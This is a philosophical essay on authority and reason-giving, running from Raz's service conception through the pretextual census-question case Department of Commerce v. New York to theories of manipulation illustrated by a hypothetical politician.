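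An explanation could make that possible. If he says that a field needs draining because of the clay, and she knows that the soil there is sand, she has probably found one of the 7. With such explanations, she might correct 5 of his mistakes, reject only 2 of his correct answers, and score 93. She could never get beyond 97, because they agree on the wrong answer to 3 questions. But if the explanations only make her feel well informed, so that she trusts her own view more often, her score will fall.

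Even if their errors are not independent, she should follow him unless she has some particular sign that he has gone wrong. If all of his mistakes fall on questions that she also gets wrong, they disagree on 20 questions and he is right on all of them. If all of his mistakes fall on questions that she gets right, they disagree on 40 and he is right on 30.

It matters more whether he is the better judge of every kind of question. Suppose 20 of the hundred questions are about drainage. She gets 19 of these right and he gets 14, because she has watched the water run off those fields for years. Of the other 80, he gets 76 right and she gets 51. He still gets 90 right in total and she gets 70, but if she trusts herself about drainage and him about everything else, she gets 95. Raz's account allows for this, because under it he can have authority over her on some questions and not others.

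Unlike the arbitrator, who gave the farmer a boundary to respect, the adviser gives her answers to believe. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argues that pre-emption applies to belief too. Her thesis, which McMyler examines, is that the fact that an authority believes something is a reason for another person to believe it, and that this reason replaces the person's other relevant reasons instead of adding to them.

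The hundred questions give one reason to resist this. When the farmer and the adviser agree, they are right in 63 of 66 cases (about 95 per cent). When they disagree, the adviser is right in 27 of 34 (about 79 per cent). She should give his answer either way, so replacement is a good rule for choosing an answer. But it is a poor rule for deciding how confident to be, because her own judgment is still evidence, and she should be less sure of his answer when it conflicts with hers.

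McMyler also objects that people give orders to give others a reason, but do not hold beliefs for that purpose. A visitor who cannot find a lecture room might follow people who are going to the lecture, but none of them has thereby exercised authority over him. McMyler thinks the thesis fares better when an expert tells someone something, but he still doubts that pre-emptive reasons for belief make sense. Raz's exclusionary reasons are reasons not to *act* for certain reasons, and refraining from acting for a reason is itself something a person can do. McMyler finds nothing comparable in belief.

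### Knowing whom to obey

The farmer cannot use any of this unless she knows that the adviser is the better judge. She can't learn that by counting their disagreements, because he counts the same 34 and could just as easily conclude that she is the one who needs advice. Raz holds that someone has authority only if the people subject to it can know, by reasonable inquiry, that that person meets the conditions of legitimacy. Otherwise, Raz writes, their belief in the authority would be "haphazard", and they would follow the right person only by luck. How far they ought to inquire depends on how much is at stake. Similarly, the philosopher Seth Lazar's publicity requirement is that a community must be able to tell whether those who govern it do so legitimately.

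Knowability gives the arbitrator a reason to explain himself apart from persuading the woman. The farmer can check her adviser's past answers against what happened later, such as whether an undrained field flooded, but no later event will show that the man should have had the dry field. The farmers can ask about the arbitrator's reputation and make sure he has no stake in the land, but his reasons may be the best evidence they can get. If he mentions the man's years of work on the field by the stream, they learn that he considered at least one thing he should have. If he says he never rules for people who buy land and let others work it, the woman learns that he had made up his mind before she came in.

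His explanation can serve this purpose without convincing her. She only has to see that he considered the right things and weighed them as a competent person might. Other evidence could serve the same purpose. If he has divided forty farms in the district and even the losers recommend him, the farmers don't need his reasons.

Placani doubts that anyone could satisfy the knowability condition. She starts from Raz's distinction between believing a claim and accepting it, which means acting on the assumption that it is true because one believes there is good reason to do so. Under the normal justification thesis, the woman will do better if she treats the arbitrator's rulings as binding. Placani argues that this gives her a reason to act as if he had authority but no reason to believe that he has it, and the knowability condition requires that belief.

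The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar objection in a way that would also work here. For Raz, to have a duty is to have a reason that pre-empts other reasons and applies whatever one wants. If the arbitrator's ruling gives the woman such a reason, he has authority over her, and she has nothing further to find out. One can reject this idea of duty, but Placani would have to argue against it for her objection to succeed.

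Placani next asks how people can compare the value of conforming to reason with the value of deciding for themselves. A yacht-club member who doesn't care about slides can easily do this. A farmer whose family has always settled its own boundaries may have no common measure for the two. Raz concedes that in such cases it may be undetermined whether a person is subject to authority, and calls the result "uncomfortable". Placani infers that people sometimes cannot know whether an authority is legitimate. She is right, but this limits Raz's account more than it refutes it. But the farmers in this case showed what they cared about when they went to an arbitrator.

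Placani's remaining objection is more serious for them. Raz says that following an authority brings people closer to "right reason", but he never fully explains what right reason is or how anyone could find out. To check whether the arbitrator judges better than she does, the woman needs some idea of what a fair division would be, and that is what she and her neighbour disagreed about. If she uses her own principle, she will count every ruling against her as evidence of his incompetence, but without it she has little to test him by. Placani also cites Martin, who sees a conflict between having to keep assessing an authority and having to leave the excluded reasons alone.

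Martin's conflict is partly avoidable, since Raz excludes acting on those reasons but not thinking about them. The woman could review the arbitrator's record and still respect the boundary. She could also check whether he rules the same way when the parties change places, or test him on divisions about which she and her neighbour agree. The more their values differ, though, the fewer of these agreed cases there will be.

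Kirby finds a similar difficulty in Raz's account of government. He asks whether a person must believe an authority is legitimate before it has authority over her. Some passages in Raz imply that she must. Raz says that people who follow an authority keep their self-reliance, because each uses her own judgment to recognise it. Elsewhere Raz says that a government can have authority over people who reject the case for it, and he mentions Nazis and religious extremists as people the rest of us need a government to control.

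Raz might reconcile these claims by appealing to his view that justifications are "in principle publicly available", so that people of normal capacities could come to understand them. Kirby replies with a case in which Robert Nozick's libertarian theory is true, but John Rawls studies it at length and remains unconvinced. Kirby cannot see what it would mean to say that Rawls could have known it "in principle". He concludes that Raz must give up either self-reliance or authority over people who disagree this deeply. Raz faces the same choice over the segregationist who rejected the court's order.

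### Whether being right is enough

The moral philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that an adviser doesn't gain authority over anyone just because everyone can see how good he is. His example, recounted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is a financial adviser whose client would do better by treating his instructions as binding than by choosing her own investments. If she ignores them, she may lose money, but he has no standing to demand that she comply, and she doesn't have to answer to him. Darwall considers that standing part of authority.

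*Three Conceptions of Practical Authority* (Star and Delmas, 2011) explains why Darwall thinks expertise could never supply authority. On his view, claims to authority, valid demands and accountability all depend on one another, and nothing outside this circle can establish any of them. If a man is standing on a woman's foot, she needs no special knowledge to demand that he get off it. Darwall also imagines an alarm clock with a recorded voice that orders its owner out of bed. The owner might do well to treat the order as binding, but the clock has no authority over him. Nor would a person he hired to stand by the bed and give the same order. McMyler makes a similar point about a car's satellite navigation. A driver can let it replace her own judgment about the route without obeying it. He suggests that an authority takes on part of the responsibility for what people do on its word, which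 no instrument can do.

Raz replied that he and Darwall were explaining different things. He wanted to explain the power to impose duties, and he thought a person could have a duty without owing it to whoever imposed it. His reply still seems to give the client a duty to invest as her adviser tells her, which sounds wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests two answers Raz could give. The adviser may be giving only conditional recommendations, which the client can decline because she is free not to pursue the money. Or the independence condition may apply, because it matters more that she run her own finances than that she invest well. In *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, McBride (2011) reads Raz's reply as depending on two epistemic principles.

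Star and Delmas side with Raz. They suspect that people balk at the authority of coaches and cooking teachers because such instructors rarely know what is best for another adult. If a teacher did know this, and her student had good grounds for thinking so, Star and Delmas would find it natural to say that she has authority over him. They are even willing to consider that the alarm clock has some authority.

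Star and Delmas then compare a life coach with a stranger who has secretly collected accurate information about someone and gives that person a life-changing instruction. The stranger seems to have no authority, while a coach with the same information might. Darwall could attribute the difference to the coach's contract. Star and Delmas think trust explains it equally well, since the client has good grounds to trust the coach but not the stranger.

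The farmers' case can help separate these explanations. Suppose a retired surveyor lives next door, and both farmers know from long experience that nobody in the county divides land more fairly. Without being asked, she tells them where the boundary should go. Like the oceanographer on the beach, she is worth listening to, but in Hobbes's terms she has only given counsel. If they had asked her to arbitrate and promised to accept the result, the same words would have bound them. They trust her equally in both cases, so trust can't explain the difference. Himma makes this objection in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*.

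The normal justification thesis also has trouble with cases where odd circumstances make obeying the better way for someone to act on their own reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses one that Thomas Christiano adapts from Bernard Williams. The Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he rightly thinks he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. George serves his own reasons best by taking the job and doing as the Nazis direct, so the thesis implies they have authority over him.

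Nathan Adams would deny that the Nazis have legitimate authority over George, because he requires an authority to be trustworthy and to recognise the responsibility that comes with its power. Raz could also appeal to the dependence thesis, since the Nazis do not base their orders on George's reasons for slowing production. Either reply avoids the absurd result, but accepting either means conceding that an authority is not legitimate just because George would do better by obeying it.

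Procedure also matters. If the arbitrator had heard only the man, the woman could object even to a fair division. Similar complaints arise about states. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis fails as a test of whether a democracy is legitimate, and *Raz on Authority and Democracy* argues that a democracy's authority depends partly on the morality of its procedures.

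Kirby reports that, for Raz, consent can at most make an authority legitimate when it already almost meets the other conditions. The surveyor example suggests that agreement matters more than that in private disputes, since the farmers' agreement turns her advice into a ruling. But agreement is not always enough. If the man had bribed the arbitrator, the woman's promise to accept the ruling would not bind her.

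None of the conditions one might add to Raz's account requires the arbitrator to argue for his ruling. There have to be reasons for dividing the land one way or another, he has to have weighed them, and the farmers need grounds for trusting him to do it. If they already have those grounds, he can give them a map with the line drawn on it and no explanation. A cousin who is usually wrong about land might make an excellent argument for a different line. The woman may find it far more convincing than anything the arbitrator could have said, but the cousin has no authority over the boundary, and she still has to build the fence along the arbitrator's line.

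## The census question: an adequate reason that was not the real one

Unlike the farmers' arbitrator, who can hand them a map and say nothing, a US government agency usually has to give reasons for its decisions, and a court can cancel a decision if the reasons are missing or bad. The Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned an official who gave a presentable reason that seemed to have played no part in his decision. Five of the nine justices found his choice reasonable and five rejected his explanation of it, with only Chief Justice John Roberts in both majorities.

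### How the question got its purpose

The US Constitution requires a count of the population every ten years. The count determines how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives, and officials also use it to share out federal money and draw electoral districts. Congress has left the census to the Secretary of Commerce, who may conduct it "in such form and content as he may determine". In March 2018 the Secretary, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask every household about citizenship.

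With one exception, every census from 1820 to 2000 had asked at least some people about their citizenship or birthplace. But no census since 1950 had asked everyone, and the Census Bureau had long opposed asking everyone again because it thought noncitizens would be afraid to return the form. It expected that doing so would lower response rates among noncitizen households by 5.1 per cent. Several states stood to lose federal money if the census missed as few as 2 per cent of those households.

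Ross wrote that he was acting at the request of the Department of Justice, which wanted better data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Act forbids officials to draw districts that dilute minority votes. In vote-dilution cases, courts ask whether a minority could make up a majority of the voting-age citizens in a district. The existing survey did not report citizenship for individual census blocks, the small areas that mapmakers combine into districts.

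States, cities and immigrant organisations sued. The government gave the trial court the documents that Ross had considered, and soon added a second memo from him. In it, Ross disclosed that he had been thinking about the question since early 2017 and had himself asked whether the Department of Justice would request it. The plaintiffs argued that other documents must be missing, and the two sides eventually added more than 12,000 pages to the record.

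The new documents showed that Ross had started work on the question about a week after taking office, with no sign that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but thought his own job was to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get requests for it from the Department of Homeland Security and the office that runs the immigration courts, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. When that failed, he asked staff whether Ross could add the question without a request.

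Commerce staff also suggested approaching the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which showed no interest until Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. The Justice Department's December 2017 letter drew heavily on material from Ross's staff and advisers. The department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data. Justice Stephen Breyer writes that the official who wrote the letter later agreed that the question was "not necessary" for enforcing the Act.

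### Two majorities

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court explained that judges applying this standard check whether an official looked at the relevant data and gave a satisfactory explanation connecting the facts to his choice. They may not ask whether he made the best choice.

The Bureau had recommended leaving the question out and using records that other agencies already held, which covered about 90 per cent of the population. It would have to estimate the citizenship of the other 35 million people with a statistical model that did not yet exist. Asking the question and filling the gaps from records would leave only 13.8 million people to estimate, but it would also produce about 500,000 false answers and 9.5 million answers that conflicted with the records. The Bureau admitted that it would probably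 never have a fully adequate way to check its model, which Roberts summarised as "maybe, maybe not". He and the four other conservative justices held that Ross could reasonably prefer the more complete data and accept the risk to response rates.

Breyer and the three other liberal justices thought this was wrong. For people whose citizenship the Bureau already had on record, the question could at best confirm what it knew, and the Bureau expected about a third of the noncitizens in that group who answered to say they were citizens. For everyone else, the Bureau thought its model would be more accurate than the answers. Breyer also could find no one who had given an example of voting-rights enforcement suffering because the citizenship data came from samples, as it had since the Voting Rights Act became law in 1965.

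Breyer's statistical argument is hard to answer, because the Bureau had told Ross that the question would make the citizenship data worse. If Breyer is right, Ross's reason was bad as well as false. But Roberts thought the choice was defensible and still ruled against Ross, this time with the votes of the four liberals.

Roberts saw nothing wrong with an official who arrives with a policy in mind, sounds out other agencies and has lawyers work up a legal basis for it. He also agreed that courts should not reject a stated reason just because there were unstated ones, or because politics influenced the decision. But voting rights was the only reason Ross gave, and it "seems to have been contrived". Ross had presented the request as routine, though his department had gone to great lengths to obtain it. Quoting an earlier judge, Roberts wrote that courts are "not required to exhibit a naiveté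 from which ordinary citizens are free". Lawyers usually call such a reason a "pretext". The Court sent the matter back to the Commerce Department and said expressly that it was not holding the decision itself invalid.

The ruling, on 27 June, left the department very little time. SCOTUSblog, which covers the Court, pointed out that day that the administration could try again, but that it had repeatedly told the justices it had to finalise the form by the end of June. According to NWPB's *Supreme Court Leaves Citizenship Question Blocked For Now From 2020 Census*, three district courts had found Ross's explanation pretextual, and a House committee had voted to hold him and the Attorney General in contempt for failing to produce documents.

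In July the government dropped the question, and President Trump ordered agencies to share their citizenship records with the Commerce Department instead. This was close to what the Bureau had recommended. The Congressional Research Service (2019) thought the change probably made the remaining lawsuits moot. The Supreme Court never established why Ross had wanted the question. The trial judge had concluded only that his reasons were unknown and had nothing to do with the Voting Rights Act.

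### Grounds given at the time

American courts already had a rule against defending an agency's decision with reasons given only afterwards. The rule comes from a dispute about shares. Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, was considering plans to reorganise the company. The commission refused to let them exchange this stock on the same terms as other holders, because it wrongly believed that earlier court decisions forbade it. The commission then defended its order by appealing to its own experience of how such trading works, but the Supreme Court (1943) held in *SEC v. Chenery* that a court cannot uphold an agency's order unless the grounds on which the agency acted can support it.

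The commission reconsidered and reached the same result in a new order that set out the argument from experience. In 1947 the Court upheld that order in an opinion by Justice Murphy. Unlike Ross, who had three days, the commission had as much time as it needed to explain itself properly, so the managers eventually lost despite winning the first case.

*Chenery* requires more than Friedrich did, since he asked only that reasons be available. On his view, the commission's first order might have had authority all along, because there was a good argument for it that nobody had yet made. Under *Chenery*, that argument can't support the order until the commission adopts it.

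Kevin Stack observes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment for which the lower court gave the wrong reasons. He thinks distrust of agency lawyers can't fully explain why courts treat agencies more strictly. Part of the explanation may be that Congress gives decisions to particular officials, as it gave the choice about the census to the Secretary. If a government lawyer thinks of a good argument for the census question two years later, he shows that a sensible Secretary might have chosen to ask it, but Congress didn't give the lawyer that choice.

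Ross gave his reason himself, in writing, when he announced the decision. If *Chenery* is only a rule about timing, he complied with it. But "the grounds upon which the agency acted" could mean either the grounds it announced or the reasons that motivated it. The two are usually close enough that a court need not choose. Justice Clarence Thomas relied on a passage in *Chenery* about the grounds that the record discloses, and he thought Ross's memo had disclosed a good one. Roberts in effect required that the announced grounds also be real. His reading fits the rule better, because it would be odd to bar lawyers from making up a ground after the decision but let an official make one up just before he announces it.

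### What the reasons are for

Whether a contrived reason matters depends on why the law requires officials to give reasons. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) distinguishes four purposes of this requirement to support an argument about AI systems.

One purpose of requiring reasons is to improve the decision. An official who knows he will have to explain himself takes more care and tends to avoid decisions he could not defend. Even Ross's stated reason may have improved his decision a little. Thomas points out that Ross at first favoured simply asking the question, but chose to combine it with agency records after hearing the Bureau's objections. Having said that he wanted good citizenship data, he had to take some interest in how to get it, though there was never a chance that this reason would lead him to drop the question.

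A reason like this also doesn't constrain the next decision. A member of Friedrich's hiring board who judges candidates by their faces could argue for variety this year and for another Yale graduate next year, depending on whose face he liked. Each appointment would look well reasoned, but a candidate who studied the earlier appointments would learn nothing about how to get the job.

Reasons also let people challenge a decision, because an argument is easier to rebut than a bare announcement. The census plaintiffs could dispute whether block-by-block data would help minority voters. But even if they had won that dispute, Ross would still have had his real reason for wanting the question, and he could have offered another argument for it. Roberts wrote that the law requires reasons that courts and the public can scrutinise, and that Ross had supplied "more of a distraction".

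Giving people the real reason also shows them respect. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned coercion "denies our moral agency and our political standing". The law requires everyone to answer the census truthfully. If officials tell a family honestly why they are asking about citizenship, the family can consider the reason and object to it, whereas an invented reason can lead the family to spend its time objecting to something that never mattered. In one respect this is worse than silence, because a family given no reason at least knows that the reason is missing.

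The fourth purpose is to support the authority of whoever decides. People accept decisions more readily when they see reasons for them, and an official who cares about his reputation will try to have good ones. A contrived reason can win acceptance as well as a real one, as long as nobody finds out it was contrived. Citing voting rights may even have been shrewd, because many of the people most likely to object to the question cared about the Voting Rights Act. Because a contrived reason can persuade people whatever the official's own reasons were, it serves this purpose better than it serves the other three.

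### Whether a good reason should be enough

Thomas, joined by Justices Neil Gorsuch and Brett Kavanaugh, thought the case should have ended once the Court found the explanation adequate. The Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted that an otherwise adequate reason was sincere.

His view is a strong one. Whatever Ross's motives were, the form would have carried the same question, produced the same data and frightened off the same people. If a lifeguard calls swimmers out of a current only because he wants to go home early, they are still safer out of the water, and his motive is not a normative reason for or against getting out. The Court also left Ross free to make the same choice again with a better explanation. The public may gain little from sending an official away to write a more honest memo.

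It gains a reason that the official is willing to defend in public and that Congress, courts and voters can judge. If Ross's real reason was respectable, he would have lost little by giving it.

Deferring to Ross, as Thomas wanted, also makes sense only if Ross exercised some judgment. Roberts upheld the choice because the evidence allowed several reasonable answers and Congress had left it to the Secretary to weigh them. Ross claimed to have weighed the value of better citizenship data for enforcing the Act against the risk of a worse count. If he did not want the data for that purpose, he never weighed the two. He would then be like the arbitrator who awards the field by the stream to the man he hopes to buy it from, and a court that deferred to him would be deferring to a judgment he had not made.

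Thomas also disputed the facts. He thought the evidence showed at most that Ross had several reasons. He took the approach to Homeland Security as a sign that the policy director believed citizenship data could also help with immigration and national security. Five other Justice Department lawyers had reviewed the letter requesting the question. Nothing proved that Ross secretly believed the question would not help enforce the Voting Rights Act.

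The government had proposed a similar test when it tried to keep its officials from testifying. According to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. U.S. District Court for the Southern District*, the government asked whether a court may probe officials' thinking without evidence that the decision-maker disbelieved the stated reasons, had irreversibly prejudged the matter or had acted on a legally forbidden basis. But disbelief is too narrow a test, because people can believe a reason without acting on it. A man who buys a red sports car for its looks may tell his wife that he chose it for the brakes. Even if he is right about the brakes and sincerely believes what he says about them, he has misled her about why he bought the car. Ross, too, may have believed that voting-rights lawyers could use the data.

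Most officials have mixed motives, and in such cases Roberts and Thomas are closer than their language suggests. Thomas would find a pretext only if the stated reason played no part in the decision, and Roberts distinguished Ross from the typical official, who has both stated and unstated reasons. Suppose a mayor closes the street outside a school to cars because she worries about the children, but also because her brother owns a café there and wants to put tables outside. Under either opinion, she could mention only the children, and a court would probably let the closure stand even if her brother had mattered more.

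That is a lenient standard. A stricter court might ask whether the mayor would have closed the street if her brother had sold the café, but she may not know the answer herself. Seeing what happens when the stated reason goes away is often easier. If the school moves across town and the mayor keeps the street closed and begins to talk about air quality, the children were probably not the main reason. Something similar had happened before Ross settled on voting rights. His staff had tried to get a request for the question on immigration enforcement grounds, and when they could not, the plan to add it continued anyway.

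The dissenters were more worried about what other judges would do with the ruling. Justice Samuel Alito feared that any of about 1,000 district judges could now order Cabinet officers to answer questions whenever someone alleged an unstated motive. Thomas gave the example of the Federal Communications Commission's 2015 order bringing broadband under the rules for telecommunications services. A dissenting commissioner said the only reason for it was that President Obama had told the commission to do it. Thomas thought opponents could have attacked the order's stated reasons as a pretext, on evidence much like the evidence against Ross. He hoped people would come to see the census ruling as "a ticket good for this day and this train only" that would not apply to later cases.

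The example should caution anyone who likes the ruling only because they disliked the citizenship question. But Roberts had said that courts may not set aside a policy solely because a president's priorities prompted it. The commission's opponents would have had to show that its stated grounds were a sham, which they could not do by pointing to a president's wishes. Roberts also kept the requirement of a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before a court looks into officials' minds, and he agreed with the government that the trial judge had ordered such an inquiry too early. However, he then excused the mistake because of what turned up in the additional documents, which may encourage other judges to take the same risk.

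A pretext rule may also teach officials to hide their motives better. Ross lost partly because of his staff's emails, and partly because the government filed a memo admitting that he had approached the Justice Department first. The next Secretary might make such plans by phone and file only what is required. That would be a real loss, because the memo was the government's most candid disclosure to the court up to that point and led to the discovery of everything else.

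Still, officials who want to hide a motive have to act as if the stated reason were true, not just write fewer emails. The Justice Department would have had to accept the Census Bureau's invitation to talk. Breyer notes that the Bureau had offered to supply citizenship data for each block from existing records, which would have addressed every complaint in the department's letter. The department would then have had to withdraw its request or find a fault in the offer. If it found none, Ross would have lost the only reason he had given for the question.

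## The advocate who gives good reasons he does not care about

It is hard to tell from the census case how much Ross's insincerity mattered by itself, because his reason may also have been a bad one. It would be easier to tell with a speaker whose reasons were good, like the candidate Green in the philosopher Moti Gorin's *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (2014). Green runs for President of the United States only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she would lose if she made this her main promise, so she asks polling experts what voters care about most and adopts the popular position on everything except emissions, whether or not she agrees with it. She argues persuasively for these positions and wins. Once in office, she pushes environmental policies that most of her voters oppose.

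Gorin adds that the popular policies might also be the correct ones, in which case people who voted for Green's platform had good reasons to do so. He still thinks she acted manipulatively.

Suppose one of these policies is to keep small rural maternity wards open. Green argues that when a ward closes, women in labour have to drive an hour or more to the next one, and more babies die. Her figures are accurate and her conclusion follows from them. But she chose this argument because a test audience liked it, and would have told an invented story about a hospital owner's yacht if the audience had preferred that. This fits Gorin's general picture of manipulators, though he does not say it about Green. He agrees with the philosopher Claudia Mills that manipulators judge reasons "not by their quality but by their efficacy", and points out that a good reason is sometimes the more effective one.

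### Whether the voters' beliefs are justified

One voter looks up Green's figures, thinks about the argument for a few days and decides that the wards should stay open. Her belief is justified because the figures and the reasoning support it. Green's motives don't affect how many babies die, so her belief would be just as well supported if she had found the argument in an unsigned leaflet.

The voter's brother takes Green's word for the figures. Whether his belief is justified depends on his grounds for trusting her. If she has told the truth whenever he could check, he may be reasonable to believe her. But he is also lucky, because she would have given him false figures if those had been more persuasive.

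In another of Gorin's cases, a man plans to tell a woman an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure she will believe it, he spends the two months giving her sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people when they lie. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks she had good reason to trust him, and that he was manipulating her the whole time.

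If Gorin is right, people can manipulate others into justified beliefs. It is more familiar for people to give others unjustified beliefs without manipulating them. For example, an uncle who sincerely repeats a bad argument about vaccines may leave his niece with an unjustified belief.

The voters also have beliefs about Green herself. The careful voter and her brother both wrongly expect Green to spend her presidency on things like maternity wards. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, describes manipulation as a way of getting people to do what they were not initially inclined to do. Many of Green's voters already wanted to keep the wards, so her speeches may have changed their votes more than their opinions. Their votes depended on what they believed about her.

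So in Gorin's example, Green doesn't care whether her arguments are good, and she also hides her main aim from people who might vote against her if they knew it. We can separate the two by considering a careerist who makes the same speech about the wards for the same reason but has no secret plans. She wants to be President, and she will keep her promises because she wants a second term. She would still have told the yacht story if it had tested better.

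### Bypassing reason

When people call an influence manipulation, they usually mean that something is wrong with how it works on a person, whatever it gets the person to do. Philosophers disagree about what makes it wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most of their theories into three groups, according to whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, tricking people or pressuring them. Neither candidate pressures anyone, so only bypassing and trickery matter here.

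If subliminal advertising worked the way people imagine, a message saying "Drink Coke" would make viewers buy it without thinking. That would be a clear case of bypassing reason, but hardly anything else would be. Even a guilt trip works partly by giving its target something to think about.

Gorin therefore considers a broader theory, on which a manipulator may bypass a person's reason or subvert it. A man who doesn't want to go to the theatre might interfere with his companion's reasoning by setting off her compulsion to check the stove, so that they turn back and miss the play. But Gorin thinks a manipulator can also exploit a flaw already in someone's reasoning without interfering with it. He imagines a Dr Rasmussin, who believes that a treatment would be wasted on his ninety-year-old patient, though she wants every treatment available. Instead of telling her that 90 per cent of patients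 survive it, he tells her, just as truthfully, that 10 per cent do not, and she decides against it.

Dr Rasmussin gets his patient to act against her own aims, but Gorin's next manipulator, James, doesn't do this to his cousin Jacques. Jacques believes that life would have no meaning without God, and that a meaningless life would not be worth living. James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, finds the best arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself. He reasoned well, given what he believed. We can say that James subverted Jacques's reason only if the function of reason is to lead people to what they really ought to do, and not just to what follows from their present beliefs.

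But Green's voters both reason well and reach the right conclusion about the wards. Gorin concludes that even the broadest version of the theory is false, because Green manipulates them without bypassing or subverting anything.

His argument works only if we agree that Green is a manipulator, and we may judge her one because of what she hides. A defender of the theory could say that she did subvert her voters' reasoning about whom to vote for, because they could not weigh a plan they did not know about. The defender could add that she didn't manipulate them about the wards, because she left that reasoning intact. On this view, the careerist doesn't manipulate anyone. The hidden plan seems to me the weak point in using Green as a counterexample. It is not obvious that the careerist would be a better one, since many people would see her as an ordinary politician rather than a manipulator.

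### Trickery

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, discusses a swindler who poses as a police officer investigating a dishonest bank teller. He asks a woman to withdraw her life savings and then disappears with them. Noggle's theory covers more than false beliefs like hers. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that on this theory beliefs should be true and relevant, emotions should fit the situation, and desires should follow what a person thinks she has reason to do. One person manipulates another by intentionally moving her away from these ideals. The standard is the manipulator's own view of what the other person ought to believe, want or feel, just as a liar says what he himself thinks is false.

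On this theory, Gorin's Green manipulates her voters because she wants them to have a false picture of her priorities. Whether the careerist manipulates hers depends on what she privately thinks about maternity wards. If she thinks they should stay open, she is moving voters towards what she takes to be the truth, so she does not manipulate them, however cynical she is. If she thinks the wards waste money, she manipulates the voters, even though she is wrong about the wards and the voters end up right. Voters would hear the same speech either way and have the same grounds for believing it.

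That result is strange, but lying has the same feature. Werner's objection is more damaging. Noggle accepts that a racist who sincerely tries to spread racial fear is not acting manipulatively. Werner imagines a racist school principal who thinks a student from an oppressed group should fear people like him, and who talks down to her to make her afraid. He also imagines a man, Egon, who believes other people's ideal condition is whatever serves Egon. On Noggle's account, Egon could deceive people all day without manipulating anyone, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal for them.

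One could avoid this by using the correct standard instead of the manipulator's own, as Jason Hanna does. Egon and the principal would then be manipulators. But the careerist would not be manipulating voters about the wards, even if she privately wanted to close them, since what she gets them to believe is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a newer theory of Noggle's, from 2025, in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. On this theory too, Gorin's Green would be a manipulator, since Green's voters chose someone whose main policy they oppose, but the careerist would not.

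### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily notice even if they tried to work out what was affecting their decision. Green's careful voter knows exactly what changed her mind about the wards, because she spent several days thinking about it, but she doesn't know why Green made the argument.

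In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk takes the theory to cover hidden aims as well as hidden methods. Gorin's Green would then be a manipulator. The careerist is harder to classify, since most voters assume that candidates want to win and could easily find out that she uses pollsters. Her influence is hidden from naive voters but not from cynical ones.

The advocate could stop manipulating people just because they came to think worse of her. This may seem odd, but courts work in much the same way. A jury knows that a barrister is paid to argue for her client and would have argued for the other side if it had hired her. She may choose her arguments only by how well they will persuade the jury, but she doesn't pretend otherwise, and few jurors would feel manipulated by a sound argument from her.

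Klenk objects that some manipulation is not hidden, and works even though the target can see what is happening. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, a father doesn't want his daughter Janice to go to New York, and spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she does. She feels guilty and cancels the trip. In one of Gorin's examples, a man competes for a promotion with a colleague who is a recovering alcoholic. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and describes the pleasures of being drunk, and does not hide why. During a bad week she gives in, and he gets the job.

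Defenders of the theory can say that these people used pressure or temptation rather than manipulation, but that would be mostly a dispute about a word. Whatever we call the influence, being open about it doesn't make it acceptable.

### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks manipulators are distinguished by a lack of concern for showing people what reasons they have. People who influence others well choose their methods partly for that purpose, while manipulators choose whatever will work. Klenk has called this attitude "careless", and in *Interpersonal Manipulation* he calls manipulators negligent. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifferent", because "careless" made people think of laziness, and many manipulators plan very carefully.

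Klenk applies this to Gorin's politician. A trickster who discovered that voters were rational and well informed would switch to rational arguments, and Klenk thinks he would still be acting manipulatively. So on his view, both Green and the careerist manipulate the careful voter, even about the wards. Of the four theories, this is the only one on which the careerist's indifference is enough for manipulation.

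Klenk's theory may apply to too many people, since the barrister also picks her arguments by their effect. Klenk could reply that the court gives her this role to bring out the reasons on both sides. His theory allows this reply because it is based on the function of an influence as well as on anyone's intentions. He wants it to cover websites that make subscriptions hard to cancel, for example, whether or not any designer meant to trap people. But elections might have the same function as the court. If rival candidates expose one another's bad arguments, the careerist has much the same excuse as the barrister.

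A speaker's willingness to use bad reasons is also not enough to make her use of good ones manipulative. Suppose a paediatrician gives two parents an honest, accurate case for an urgent operation, and they agree. If they had refused, she would have lied to them to save the child. That doesn't mean she manipulated them, because she chose the honest case so that they would understand it, and would have given up that aim only in an emergency. The careerist never had that aim, but an observer would find it very hard to tell the two apart.

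Klenk admits that his criterion is hard to apply, and suggests comparing the method someone chose with the one she would have chosen if she had wanted to reveal reasons. This comparison doesn't help with the careerist's speech, because an honest candidate who wanted voters to understand the case for the wards would have given the same figures and drawn the same conclusion.

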